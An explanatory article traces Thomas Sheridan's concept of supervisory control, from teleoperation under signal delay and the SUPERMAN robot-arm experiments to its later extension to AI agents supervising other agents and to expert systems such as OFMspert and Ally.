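# Sheridan's definition of supervisory control and its extension from human operators to artificial agents

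## Control loops, operators and agents

Supervisory control divides work between a person and a machine. The person sets goals and reads reports. A computer at the machine repeatedly measures what is happening, works out the next action and carries it out without waiting for the person. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the idea in the 1960s with his colleague William Ferrell, who was studying how people on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon.

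Sheridan (born 1929) trained as a mechanical engineer. As a young officer during the Korean War, he served at the Air Force's aeromedical laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, where he rode centrifuges and ejection seats as an experimental subject. He traces his interest in people and machines to those rides in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Fellow Profile*. MIT then let him combine a doctorate in engineering with psychology courses at Harvard, and he spent most of his career at MIT as director of its Human-Machine Systems Laboratory. He was later a fellow at the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research center, whose biography *Thomas B. Sheridan* credits him with five books and more than 200 technical papers.

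Later writers have applied Sheridan's term "supervisory control" to arrangements in which the supervisor is a program or checks in only occasionally. Whether these still count as supervisory control depends on what the original arrangement was, starting with its control loop.

### The control loop

A home heating system has all the parts of a control loop. A thermometer in the living room is the sensor, which measures, and the boiler is the actuator, which acts on the world. A thermostat compares the measured temperature with the one somebody has set and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. The boiler warms the room, the thermometer registers the change, and the thermostat compares again. This return of information about an action's effects is feedback, and a circuit of sensor, comparison and actuator that uses it is a closed loop. A boiler on a timer, which burns from six to eight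 every morning whatever the weather, runs open loop because its effect on the room doesn't change what it does next.

Without a thermostat, a person can heat a room by reading the thermometer, opening the gas valve a little and reading the thermometer again. This is manual control, in which the person is a component of the loop and has to stay there for as long as the room needs heat. With a thermostat fixed at 20 degrees, the control is automatic and nobody has to stay.

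Suppose the household buys a programmable heating controller. Someone enters temperatures for the week, glances at the display from time to time, and overrides the program when guests come. The controller runs an inner loop, automatically sensing, deciding and acting to hold the room at the set temperature. The person runs a slower outer loop, setting goals, reading the display and changing the instructions. Whoever runs the outer loop is the supervisor, and the machine that runs the inner loop is the supervised system. Whether the heating counts as automatic or supervised depends partly on how long one watches, because it may run for an hour without intervention, but over a winter someone checks it and changes its settings.

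Real machines also fall in between. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016), a handbook chapter on robots that people control from a distance, describes a scale that runs from direct control to supervisory control. In direct control, the user commands every motion of the robot. In supervisory control, commands and reports are both high-level, and the robot needs a good deal of autonomy to carry out the commands. Shared control lies between the two, and most working systems mix these styles. As an example of shared control, researchers have proposed surgical robots that add the motion of a beating heart to the surgeon's hand movements, so that the surgeon can operate as if the heart were still.

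### Signal delay and the origin of the idea

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan defines teleoperation as the extension of a person's sensing and manipulating capability to a remote location. It developed in nuclear laboratories after 1945, when Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory built arms that copied an operator's hand movements on the far side of a shielding wall. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the tapes and cables that first linked the operator's controls to the arms, and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window, so the operator could sit as far away as the signal would carry.

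The Moon is about 239,000 miles away, so a command and the returning picture of its result take about 2.6 seconds in total at the speed of light. ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017) reports a gap of almost three seconds in conversations between the Apollo astronauts and Houston. Sending the signals through a relay satellite lengthens the delay to five to six seconds, according to Black's *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970), an MIT thesis that Sheridan supervised.

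In Earth orbit, communication delay depends more on the equipment than on the distance. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, give a round-trip delay to low orbit of at least 0.4 seconds, but five to seven seconds in practice, because computers on the satellite and at the relay stations take time to process the data. Niemeyer and colleagues report a delay of only about 20 milliseconds for ROKVISS, a German robot arm that went to the International Space Station in 2004 and had a direct link to its ground station. They give a delay of several minutes for Mars, and better equipment would do little to shorten it.

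Delay slows the work and can also make a control loop unstable. A control loop normally uses negative feedback, pushing against the error the sensor measures. Suppose a remote arm sways from side to side and the measurements arrive late. A delay of *T* seconds shifts the correction by a phase of *ωT*, where *ω* is the frequency of the sway in radians per second. When the shift reaches half a cycle (*ωT* = π, a sway with a period of 2*T*), the correction arrives after the arm has swung to the other side and pushes it further out. If the correction is also larger than the error, each swing is wider than the last. With a delay of three seconds, the dangerous period is six seconds, well within the range of ordinary hand movements. Penin and Matsumoto point out that the loop stays stable if it responds only weakly at such frequencies, which in practice means working very slowly.

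Operators also coped with the delay by making a movement, waiting for the picture to catch up, and then making the next. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, observed that most of his operators adopted this "move-and-wait" strategy spontaneously. He had used a very simple arm, so Black repeated the test with a full six-jointed one. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran a single videotape at 7.5 inches per second through two recorders with their heads 26.25 inches apart. Three students who didn't know the earlier studies then stacked blocks, moved pegs and fitted a plate over a peg, in 360 trials altogether. All three moved and waited. Their first movements were too large in every direction, and their hands drifted during the waits; even breathing shifted the controls.

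How much delay operators can tolerate in continuous control is less certain. By Penin and Matsumoto's account, Ferrell and his co-workers found that operators lost coordination at only 0.3 seconds. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, on research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the limit at a few hundred milliseconds. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study aimed at remote surgery, people switched to moving and pausing only beyond about 1.5 seconds. Between those figures, operators presumably keep using continuous control despite poorer coordination.

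Moving and waiting avoids instability because each movement is open loop, with no late feedback to disturb it. The cost is time. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had already suggested that one could predict that cost, under certain circumstances, from measurements that do not depend on delay. In simplified form, leaving out the operator's reaction time,

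*t* ≈ *t*₀ + *Nd*,

where *t*₀ is the time the task takes without delay, *N* is the number of waits and *d* is the delay. Take a job of ten seconds that needs eight waits. With a delay of three seconds it takes 34 seconds, which is a nuisance. With a delay of ten minutes, a plausible figure for Mars, it takes an hour and twenty minutes. Precise work suffers most, since it needs many small movements with a wait after each; Black found that delay consistently raised the share of time that went on final positioning.

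Distance sets a lower limit to *d*, so the quantity to reduce is *N*. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *IEEE Spectrum*, proposed putting a computer in the remote unit, making it "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". To remove a nut from a bolt, for example, an operator with direct control has to grip, turn, look, pull a little and look again, repeating this until the nut is off and waiting at every look. A computer beside the arm can run the same cycle itself. It grips the nut, turns it half a turn and pulls gently. If a force sensor registers resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, turns back and repeats. If there is no resistance, it stops and reports. The operator sends one instruction and waits once. The feedback that has to be fast stays at the remote end, so the delay cannot destabilize it and limits only how quickly the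 operator can assign tasks and learn the results.

An MIT experiment from the same year gave the idea only qualified support. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) wrote that the human should stop being an "operator" and become a "supervisor", who gives complex instructions to a machine that either carries them out or asks for more. He simulated a pair of fingers, a block and a hole on a computer screen, with automatic routines for picking up the block, finding the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. Operators could switch a routine on or off at any time. The routines reduced the demands on operators' attention more than they shortened the task, and people needed more training to use them than to control the fingers directly. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that operators wanted to watch a routine run to stay confident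 that it was doing what they had intended. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system, reported more favorable results. Completion times were lower than with manual control, and supervisory control was the preferred mode.

Direct control was still possible with delays of a few seconds. In November 1999, Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues directly controlled a robot arm on a Japanese satellite from the ground with a round-trip delay of about seven seconds, and kept the system stable while the arm traced slopes and put a peg in a hole (*Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling*, 2004). Other engineers give the operator a predictive display, a simulated arm that moves at once while the real one follows seconds later. Penin and Matsumoto describe a limit of this approach, which they call the Roseborough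 dilemma. If the simulation is poor, the commands go wrong, and if it is nearly perfect, one could program the whole task and do without the operator. They treat supervisory control as the accepted method where the delay runs to several minutes. A delay of seconds was therefore a good reason for Ferrell and Sheridan to propose supervisory control, and a delay of minutes leaves few alternatives to it.

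The Mars rovers are the standard example of supervisory control. A person sets the goal of a movement, and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it. ASU News reports that at least a day passes between deciding that the rover Curiosity should examine a rock and receiving the data, and attributes the delay to the time that commands and replies take. The signal takes only minutes, so most of the delay must come from other things, such as planning and waiting for a chance to transmit.

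Sheridan's idea of supervisory control covers nearby machines as well as remote ones, and many machines can be supervised from one command station. A machine on the spot can react faster than any distant human when it is about to hit something or drop what it holds, which Sheridan counts as an advantage even when the link has no delay. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), a history that ends in the mid-1980s, he describes six stages, from a person doing the task by hand to one person supervising several processes, each with its own computer.

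### Artificial agents

Artificial intelligence researchers encountered the idea early. Two years after the *IEEE Spectrum* article, the 1969 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence included Sheridan and Ferrell's *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*. Sheridan's later terms still described physical machines. Fong's *Space Telerobotics* cites Sheridan's 1995 definition of a telerobot as a machine that acts as a robot for short periods while a human supervisor monitors it and occasionally reprograms it.

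An artificial agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions. It need not have a body or use a language model, so a rover's driving software and a program that trades shares both qualify. A language-model agent takes a goal in ordinary language, then repeatedly has the model choose an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the result back to the model before the next choice. Such agents, working alone or in teams, now do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

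That cycle is an inner loop in the sense above, with commands in place of a boiler and their output in place of a thermometer. But an agent could also be at the other end of the link. The patent *Tele-autonomous system and method employing time/position synchrony/desynchrony* provides for a "cognitive agent" that can take over a maneuver in real time and can be either a human or a similarly intelligent AI system.

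### Three uses of the name

"Supervisory control" has two other established meanings in engineering, and a search for the term will turn up all three.

In industry, "supervisory control" usually refers to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the systems that gather readings from pipelines, waterworks and other plants and show an operator the state of the whole. The individual controllers at the pumps and valves can run without this overview. An operator who reads the screens and changes the settings is often also a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, but Sheridan was describing a relation between a person and a computer, while SCADA refers to the equipment.

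In supervisory control theory, a branch of mathematics, the supervisor is an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. It restricts what another system can do, for example by blocking a step that would lead to a forbidden state. Engineers can compute the supervisor automatically from a description of the system and the behavior they want to allow. The definition does not include a human operator.

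## Sheridan's definition and the five tasks of a supervisor

Sheridan's definition, unlike the one in supervisory control theory, has always included a person. He revised it several times over more than forty years, mostly changing what the person does and how much the person sees.

### Four wordings

In 1978 Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was working on undersea manipulators, and it defined supervisory control by describing such a device. Supervisory control was a hierarchical scheme in which a device with sensors, actuators and a computer could decide and act on its own "over short periods and restricted conditions". A person monitored the device from a distance and intermittently either operated it directly or reprogrammed it.

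The next definition came from a two-day workshop of nine experts that Sheridan chaired in Florida in February 1983. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control "in the strictest sense" to mean that one or more human operators set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act on the world) and the task environment. This definition no longer mentioned distance, and the workshop applied it to aircraft, ships, chemical plants, power stations and factory robots.

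Sheridan's 1992 book describes operators as "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" (quoted in Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019, *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*). A 2021 handbook chapter instead describes them as "setting intermittent subgoals", which are intermediate targets such as opening one valve while shutting down a pipeline. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) quote the chapter at length in *Human control of AI systems*, including another sentence in which the human "receives intermittent feedback from the computer".

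| Year | Supervisor | Commands | Information | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | "a person" | intermittent operation or reprogramming | remote monitoring | decides and acts for short periods, under restricted conditions |
| 1984 | "one or more human operators" | initial conditions, then intermittent adjustment | "receiving information" | "closes a control loop" |
| 1992 | "one or more human operators" | "intermittently programming" | "continually receiving information" | "itself closes an autonomous control loop" |
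| 2021 | "one or more human operators" | "intermittent subgoals" | "intermittent feedback" | "itself closes an inner control loop" |

Commands are intermittent in all four. Two other requirements matter for how later writers used the definition. The human condition, which never changed, requires the supervisor to be one or more human operators. The continuity condition, from 1992, requires the supervisor to continually receive information. By 2021 Sheridan had replaced it with nearly its opposite.

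The change may be smaller than it looks. "Continually" can mean "again and again" as well as "without a break", and other texts from Sheridan's circle suggest that he never expected unbroken contact. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* had the operator communicating intermittently with a computer that controlled the machine continuously. An earlier report on the same project, their *Superman* (1979), recommended that an undersea vehicle be able to carry on, stop or return to the surface by itself if the picture or the link failed. The 1983 workshop described a supervisor's behavior as more intermittent than continuous, and Sheridan had already modeled in 1970 how often a supervisor should sample a process. The 2021 passage also keeps a person involved, since it ends with the computer running its loop "while the human monitors". The wording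 therefore changed more than the arrangement did, and a writer who drops the continuity condition departs less from Sheridan than one who drops the human condition.

The 2021 wording also narrows what the computer works through, from "effectors" in 1984 and "artificial effectors" in 1992 to "electromechanical actuators". Read literally, the new phrase excludes a program that edits files or trades shares, whoever supervises it.

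### The strict and the broad definition

All of these are versions of the strict definition, in which the computer closes a control loop of its own. A thermostat fixed at 20 degrees closes such a loop, but it doesn't meet the definition's requirement for a human supervisor because nobody gives it new instructions or reads its reports.

Even a small human intervention is enough to bring such a device under the definition. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which stops the automatic closing and reverses it. The "computer" in that example is a handful of electrical relays. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is, so somebody who turns up a thermostat is also supervising it.

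Steering a robot arm with a joystick doesn't meet the definition, for the opposite reason. A computer may well be involved, but the operator closes the control loop by eye and hand, so nobody corrects the arm if the operator looks away.

A fully autonomous robot closes its own control loops, but it is not under supervisory control because it takes no further instructions and reports to nobody. Someone must have started it, and the 1984 wording does mention setting initial conditions, but that wording also requires intermittent adjustment and a flow of information. The workshop concluded that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the person has to be able to set subgoals.

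Besides the strict definition, Sheridan and Hennessy offered a broad one, under which the computer need only transform data into an integrated display or turn the operator's commands into detailed actions, even without immediate feedback. A control-room screen that condenses hundreds of readings into one diagram would qualify. Some joysticks seem to qualify too. If the operator pushes the stick to move a robot's hand forward, and a computer works out how far each of the arm's joints has to turn, the computer has turned a simple command into a complicated one without sensing anything about the task.

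In the strict case, the computer can act on new information with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. In the broad case, its detailed work may run open loop, like the boiler on a timer. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer, may be unable to tell the two cases apart. If the instruction is to turn a valve ten times, one machine might check for resistance as it turns the valve, while another just makes ten turns. Their reports of completion look the same unless the valve is stuck, which only the first machine can detect.

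### The manager and the staff

The word "supervisory" is borrowed from the relation between a manager and staff. The manager gives general directives, which the staff understand and translate into detailed actions. The staff also gather detailed results and summarize them for the manager. How involved the manager has to be depends on how intelligent the staff are. Ferrell and Sheridan had this relation in mind in 1967, with the computer in place of the staff.

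In Sheridan's account of robots in space, the supervisor sends the robot goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The robot sends back accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and raw sensor data if the supervisor asks for it. Sending raw data only on request fits the analogy with a manager well, since a manager can ask to see the invoices but doesn't normally read them all.

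By 1984, Sheridan's scheme also allowed computers to supervise other computers, much as middle managers do, provided that a person stood at the top. Participants in the 1983 workshop distinguished the computer that deals with the person from the computers below it that carry out tasks. The upper computer interprets commands, assesses the situation and gives advice, and it can serve many lower ones. Sheridan and Hennessy added that this structure may be recursive, with further levels of "computational supervision" in between.

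The workshop conjectured that a supervisor is more likely to lose control through an inappropriate action when more levels separate the supervisor from the work and when commands take longer to have their effect. It suggested a remedy that is also managerial, in which subordinates use local judgment to interpret a general order.

Trust matters in both settings. In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan listed trusting subordinates to do as directed as one of a supervisor's functions. The workshop added that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who doubts a sound system wastes time checking its low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 experiment by Wood in which relatively inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task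 to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they were better and faster at it themselves.

In an office, both the manager and the staff are people. Sheridan replaced the staff with a machine and kept the manager human, but nothing in the analogy explains why only the staff could be replaced. The workshop's members gave a practical reason. They believed that in complex technological processes a human supervisor was far better than any computer-based optimal controller at handling nonroutine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down the criteria and equations such a controller would need. Sheridan had said more casually, in a remark that Brooks quotes, that engineers automate what they understand, and "we hope the human supervisor will take care of what we don't understand". This reason depends on what machines could do at the time. If it was the main ground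 for requiring a human supervisor, the requirement could be revised as machines improve, although there may be other grounds, such as responsibility.

### Five tasks and a valve

The list of a supervisor's tasks changed between 1978 and 1984. In 1978 Sheridan's group listed four roles: planning, ordering an action, adjusting the computer while monitoring it, and intervening. A year later Brooks and Sheridan listed planning, teaching, monitoring, correcting and trusting. By 1984 learning had replaced trusting, and the five tasks have since been planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan's handbook chapters of 2012 and 2021 keep these five in the same order.

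SUPERMAN, the system that gave the 1979 report its title, illustrates each task. Thurston Brooks built it at MIT for his master's thesis, under Sheridan's supervision. It connected a computer to a six-jointed robot arm. An operator could also move the arm by hand using a "master", a second arm whose motions the first one copied. One of the system's programs opened a valve. The arm could, for example, be on an unmanned vehicle at the bottom of the sea, with the operator on a ship above.

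The operator plans before the arm moves, deciding which valve to open, which way to turn it and how the computer will detect that it is fully open. The computer cannot see the valve, but it can measure force, and a fully open valve resists further turning. The operator therefore plans for the arm to keep turning the valve until the twisting force at the wrist passes a limit.

The operator teaches the computer this plan partly by pressing buttons and partly by showing it what to do. The program has twelve commands. The operator moves the robot's hand onto the valve and presses a button to record the position, enters a command to grip, then turns the hand through half a circle and records that position too. The program then checks whether the twisting force is above 20 units. If it is, the program skips to its end, where the hand releases the valve and the screen shows the message "VALVE OPEN".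 Otherwise the hand lets go, returns to the first position and starts again.

The first of the twelve commands declares the recorded positions relative, so the computer recalculates them from wherever the hand is when the program starts. The operator therefore teaches the program only once. For the next valve, at whatever height or angle, the operator only has to place the hand on the handle and start the program.

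While the program runs, the operator monitors it on video and on a second display, where a pair of arrowheads moves down the list of commands. A cautious operator can run one command at a time, or slow the arm down. The computer also monitors the arm. If the arm hits something and the force on a joint becomes excessive, the computer beeps rapidly, flashes a warning and backs the arm away to relieve the pressure. Then it waits for the operator to decide whether to continue.

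A supervisor can intervene by taking over in an orderly way once the arm has reached its goal, or by interrupting it in an emergency. In SUPERMAN the operator did this by pressing a stop button or pulling on the master arm. Taking over by pulling on the master was awkward because the master stayed where the operator had left it while the computer moved the robot arm, so their positions no longer matched. If the robot arm had begun copying the master at once, it would have jumped. Brooks's program therefore kept the mismatch at the moment of takeover and then removed it gradually, at a rate the operator could increase.

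He tested this on two people in a simulated emergency. Each watched the arm trace a random path with a pen. When the pen entered a marked circle, the person had to take control and steer the arm around an imaginary wall as quickly and accurately as possible. Both strayed furthest just after the takeover and at the corner of the wall, one by 7.2 inches and the other by 3.5. Brooks and Sheridan thought these errors were too large to be caused by the equipment alone and attributed part of them to reaction time. Two people is a very small sample, but the difficulty is plausible, since someone who has only been watching has to start steering in the middle of a movement.

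The last task in the cycle is learning. If the force limit of 20 units stops the arm too early on a stiff valve, the operator can raise the limit, save the improved program and assign it to a single button. The computer could also learn a little. One command made it record the tool rack's new position after the rack had shifted and go there the next time.

These tasks repeat in three cycles of different lengths. In the very short cycle, the operator monitors and makes small adjustments. In the intermediate cycle, intervening leads back to teaching, and in the long one, learning leads back to planning. Sheridan and Hennessy call the shortest cycle the "inner loop", which is confusing because it still passes through a person. In the terms used so far, all three cycles belong to the outer loop, and the inner loop is what the arm does alone when it grips, turns and checks the force.

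Planning, teaching and learning are occasional by nature, so the continuity condition applies mainly to monitoring. It also applies indirectly to intervention, because an operator who isn't monitoring may not know that there is anything to interrupt.

### Ten levels of automation

The same undersea research produced a scale that became better known than the definition. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled vehicles and their manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) divided automation into ten levels. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 2, the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5, the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces the action well before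 taking it so that the person has time to stop it.

From level 7 on, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mostly in what the person is told. At level 7 the computer reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it decides what to tell the person. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

The scale excludes a plain joystick, because a computer carries out the action even at level 1. The upper levels fit Sheridan's definition less well. A person at level 8 who never asks for information receives none, and at level 9 the computer decides whether to inform the person. Neither case fits the words "continually receiving information", which Sheridan wrote fourteen years later. At level 10 the computer also chooses the goal, and it is hard to see in what sense anybody supervises it.

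Many organizations, including the US Army, adopted the scale to classify their machines. Tsamados and colleagues report that Sheridan later called it a rudimentary, qualitative idea, which he had meant as a way to think about machine behavior and human roles, never as a guideline. Other critics objected that it lacked empirical validation and ignored moral responsibility and changes of level during an operation. Sheridan's disclaimer seems right, because an engineer who chooses level 6 still faces most of the design problem, which is working out how much time is "plenty" for a particular machine and operator.

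### The SUPERMAN experiments

Sheridan and Verplank also predicted that direct control would be faster for simple tasks, because instructing a computer takes time, but that supervisory control would be faster beyond some level of complexity. Brooks built SUPERMAN partly to see whether this was true even without the signal delay that had first made supervisory control attractive. He had meant to test delayed signals and slow video as well, but these weren't ready in time, so the experiments tested direct control under its best conditions.

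Speed mattered commercially because human divers worked on average about four times faster than any remotely controlled arm. Unmanned vehicles already cost the least per hour on the bottom at most depths, but their slower work could cancel the saving.

Brooks and Sheridan chose six tasks that an undersea arm might have to perform: fetching a tool from a rack, returning it, taking a nut off a bolt, sorting thirteen blocks into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and shoveling plastic beads that stood in for the seabed. The operators watched on television, with either one camera or two, and worked in four manual modes:

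- master-slave control with force feedback, in which the robot arm copied the master and the operator felt the forces it met
- master-slave control without force feedback
- a joystick that set the speed of the arm's movement
- switches that set the speed in one direction at a time

Supervisory control was the fifth condition. How it worked depended on the task. The computer already knew where the tool rack was, so fetching a tool took one press of a button. With a nut or a valve, the operator first had to bring the hand to the right place in one of the manual modes and then start the program. The total time was therefore

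*T* = *t*ᵢ + *t*ₚ,

where *t*ᵢ is the time the operator needs to position the hand and *t*ₚ the time the computer needs to perform the task. Since *t*ₚ hardly varied, Brooks and Sheridan did not run every combination. For the nut and the valve they timed people positioning the hand during manual trials and added the computer's constant time. This and similar savings reduced the number of runs from 1,120 to 680. It also means that the supervisory times for those two tasks are partly calculations.

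Force feedback turned out to be hard to beat, as the task-by-task results in Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 report show:

| Task | Manual modes that gained no time from supervisory control |
|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | master-slave with force feedback |
| Returning a tool | master-slave with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | master-slave with force feedback |
| Sorting blocks | both master-slave modes |
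| Digging | both master-slave modes |
| Opening or closing a valve | none with one camera; the simpler modes with two |

In their later paper, Brooks and Sheridan conclude that supervisory control improved on every manual mode except master-slave control with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to error. The times are a little less favorable to supervisory control than this summary suggests. Master-slave control without force feedback was also faster at sorting and digging, where the operator has little need to feel anything. But supervisory control was faster than even master-slave control with force feedback on the valve task when the operator had only one camera, and it was faster than the joystick and the switches on practically every task.

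The results for errors favored supervisory control more consistently. The most common error under manual control was a collision, and operators also dropped the nut or seated a tool badly in the robot's hand. These errors generally became more frequent as the controls got harder to use, but operators often made fewer with the switches than with the joystick, apparently because the switches forced them to move slowly and in one direction at a time. Error rates were lower under supervisory control in almost every comparison, although for fetching tools the difference from force feedback was too small to mean much. Supervisory control also introduced a new kind of error. With two buckets and two buttons, operators occasionally pressed the wrong button, so the arm delivered the block to the wrong bucket.

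The computer was sometimes slower than a person, although in principle it could have copied the best movement a person had made. It spent time converting coordinates, calculating paths and checking sensors, and it followed rigidly defined paths where people blended one movement into the next. Brooks and Sheridan thought this was a fault of the programs of the time that later work should address, which was a reasonable guess given how little computing power they had.

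Supervisory control saved untrained operators a larger share of their time than it saved trained ones. The two untrained operators, who had three hours' practice, were slower than the trained ones in nearly all manual conditions. A beginner can skip the difficult part by using a program that a skilled person has already taught the computer. People also complained of tiredness and boredom in the manual trials and needed a rest between runs, but they did the supervisory trials back to back without complaint. Brooks and Sheridan noticed this only afterwards and didn't test it.

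When Brooks and Sheridan tried to rank the tasks by complexity, the ranking of some, including the nut and the valve, changed with the manual mode. They concluded that the relation was more complicated than Sheridan and Verplank had supposed, and that their results neither confirmed nor refuted the prediction about complexity.

The evidence is also thin because only three people performed each of the first four tasks and only one performed the last two. Brooks himself was the most experienced operator, with over 200 hours of practice. The large differences in time for the joystick and the switches would probably remain in a bigger experiment, but the narrow advantage for force feedback might not.

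A more serious limitation is that *T* excludes the time spent planning the task and teaching it to the computer. Sheridan and Verplank's prediction covered programming and execution together, but *T* includes only the time to position the hand and the time the computer takes to perform the task. Excluding the teaching time is reasonable if an operator will open a hundred valves with one program. For a job that comes up once, the hours of teaching belong in the total, and direct control could easily be faster.

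## How the definition was widened

SUPERMAN's operator was a person who watched the arm on television while the program ran, so the system met both of the conditions that later writers dropped. In paraphrase, and with those conditions in italics, Sheridan's 1992 definition is:

In Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, one or more *human* operators intermittently program a computer and *continually* receive information from it, while the computer closes its own control loop on the task.

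Removing "human", "continually", or both widens Sheridan's definition. Without "human", the operators can be of any kind, including programs. If "continually" is removed, information must still reach the operators, but at no particular rate. In every case, the computer still closes its own loop and receives instructions intermittently.

### Two independent changes

Either condition can go without the other.

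*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a human supervisor who checks on the work only occasionally. Groth, who develops Mac applications, put one agent in charge of each of his projects and told it not to build anything itself. That agent starts a separate agent for each piece of work, coordinates them and is his main point of contact. At first, a colored dot in each agent's title showed him whether work was ready for his decision, needed his input or was stuck.

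The opposite combination, an artificial supervisor with a steady supply of information, appears in a production system at the University of Stuttgart. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) used one language model as a manager that assigns work to other language models, each of which controls a piece of equipment, and follows their progress through a running log of events.

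Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with agents, has an experimental feature that requires neither condition. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how one agent can lead a team of others. The teammates work independently, and the lead receives a notification when one sends a message, finishes or fails.

| | Information arrives continually | Information arrives occasionally |
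|---|---|---|
| **Human supervisor** | SUPERMAN: the operator watches the arm on video | Groth's projects: a lead agent comes to him for decisions |
| **Any agent as supervisor** | Xia and colleagues' production system: a manager program follows an event log | Claude Code teams: a lead agent hears when a teammate finishes or writes |

The lower row includes the upper one, since a person is also an agent. The boundary between the columns is less clear, because the Stuttgart manager receives entries only when something changes, and Groth could read his agents' conversations all day if he wanted to. A system belongs in the right-hand column if it normally runs between reports without a supervisor following it.

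Groth's arrangement also has two supervisors. Groth supervises the lead agent, as in the upper row, and the lead agent supervises the agents that build, as in the lower row.

### Expert systems as advisers and associates

Sheridan's definition widened gradually to include artificial supervisors, through several lines of work on practical problems. No single author seems to have rewritten it. One of these problems in the 1980s was what to do with expert systems, programs that answer questions by applying rules from a human specialist.

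In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) treated an expert system as an adviser that answers the operator's questions. He thought a second person doing the same job might as well occupy the same place in the diagram. He drew a different, more complicated diagram for a second person who was also entitled to give commands, but he did not draw one for a program with that entitlement. The report's glossary defines supervisory control as a situation in which "a person" interprets events with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer that pursues them.

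In Sheridan's account, programs could already pass commands on, but the commands came from the human supervisor. He compared the expert system to an organization's research staff, and the computer that coordinates the lower-level machines to the organization's command staff.

NASA had a more pressing reason to ask how much a program could do, because people had to watch its largely automated satellite control centers around the clock. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control*, a set of slides on research for the agency, presents a choice between "replacing" the human operator and "amplifying" the operator's abilities. The Georgia Tech researchers chose to amplify them because they wanted to make up for known human limitations while keeping the versatility of human skills.

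Their program was OFMspert, short for "operator function model expert system". According to *Operator Function Modeling* (1990), the final report on four years of this work, Kenny Rubin and Patty Jones designed and built the first version. It used their colleague Christine Mitchell's model of an operator's tasks, which are to control the current missions, set up equipment for unscheduled requests, compensate when the automatic schedule fails, and disconnect a mission by hand.

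To give the right help, OFMspert had to infer what the operator was trying to do. It kept a four-level record of goals, plans, tasks and actions. It filled in the upper three levels using the model and the current state of the system, and entered the operator's actual actions at the bottom. It then connected each action with the tasks it might serve. For example, if a piece of equipment failed and the operator opened the equipment schedule, OFMspert could connect that action with the task of finding a replacement, and that task with the goal of keeping the mission's data flowing.

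The researchers checked these interpretations twice, once against those of a human expert and once against operators who explained their actions aloud. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Supervisory Control* lists the average agreement for thirteen kinds of action, of which these are examples:

| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with operators' own accounts |
|---|---|---|
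| Configure equipment | 100% | 100% |
| Replace equipment | 75% | 95% |
| Open the equipment schedule | 22% | 90% |
| Open the events page | 18% | 54% |
| Open the page of pending items | 17% | 33% |

Commands that changed the equipment were easy to interpret. Requests for information were harder, presumably because operators can open a page for many reasons, including just to look. The gap for the equipment schedule is odd. If the operators' accounts are right, it was the expert who misread most of those requests.

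A later version, Ally, could also carry out control actions. The researchers had operators run a simulated NASA ground control system with either Ally or a human associate, and measured how quickly they dealt with equipment failures, software failures and requests for support. *ALLY*, a summary of the work, reports that operators with Ally did at least as well as those with a human associate, and sometimes better. The experiment tested Ally only alongside an operator, so it shows that the program could do the human associate's job, but not how it would have performed alone.

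### Distributed and sparse supervisory control

When a program shares an operator's work, it is unclear which of them is the supervisor. One answer was to treat the whole group, people and programs together, as the supervisor. This idea of distributed supervisory control already appears in the title of *Human-computer interaction in distributed supervisory control tasks*, a NASA collection on OFMspert and Ally, and Jones and Mitchell developed it further in the 1990s.

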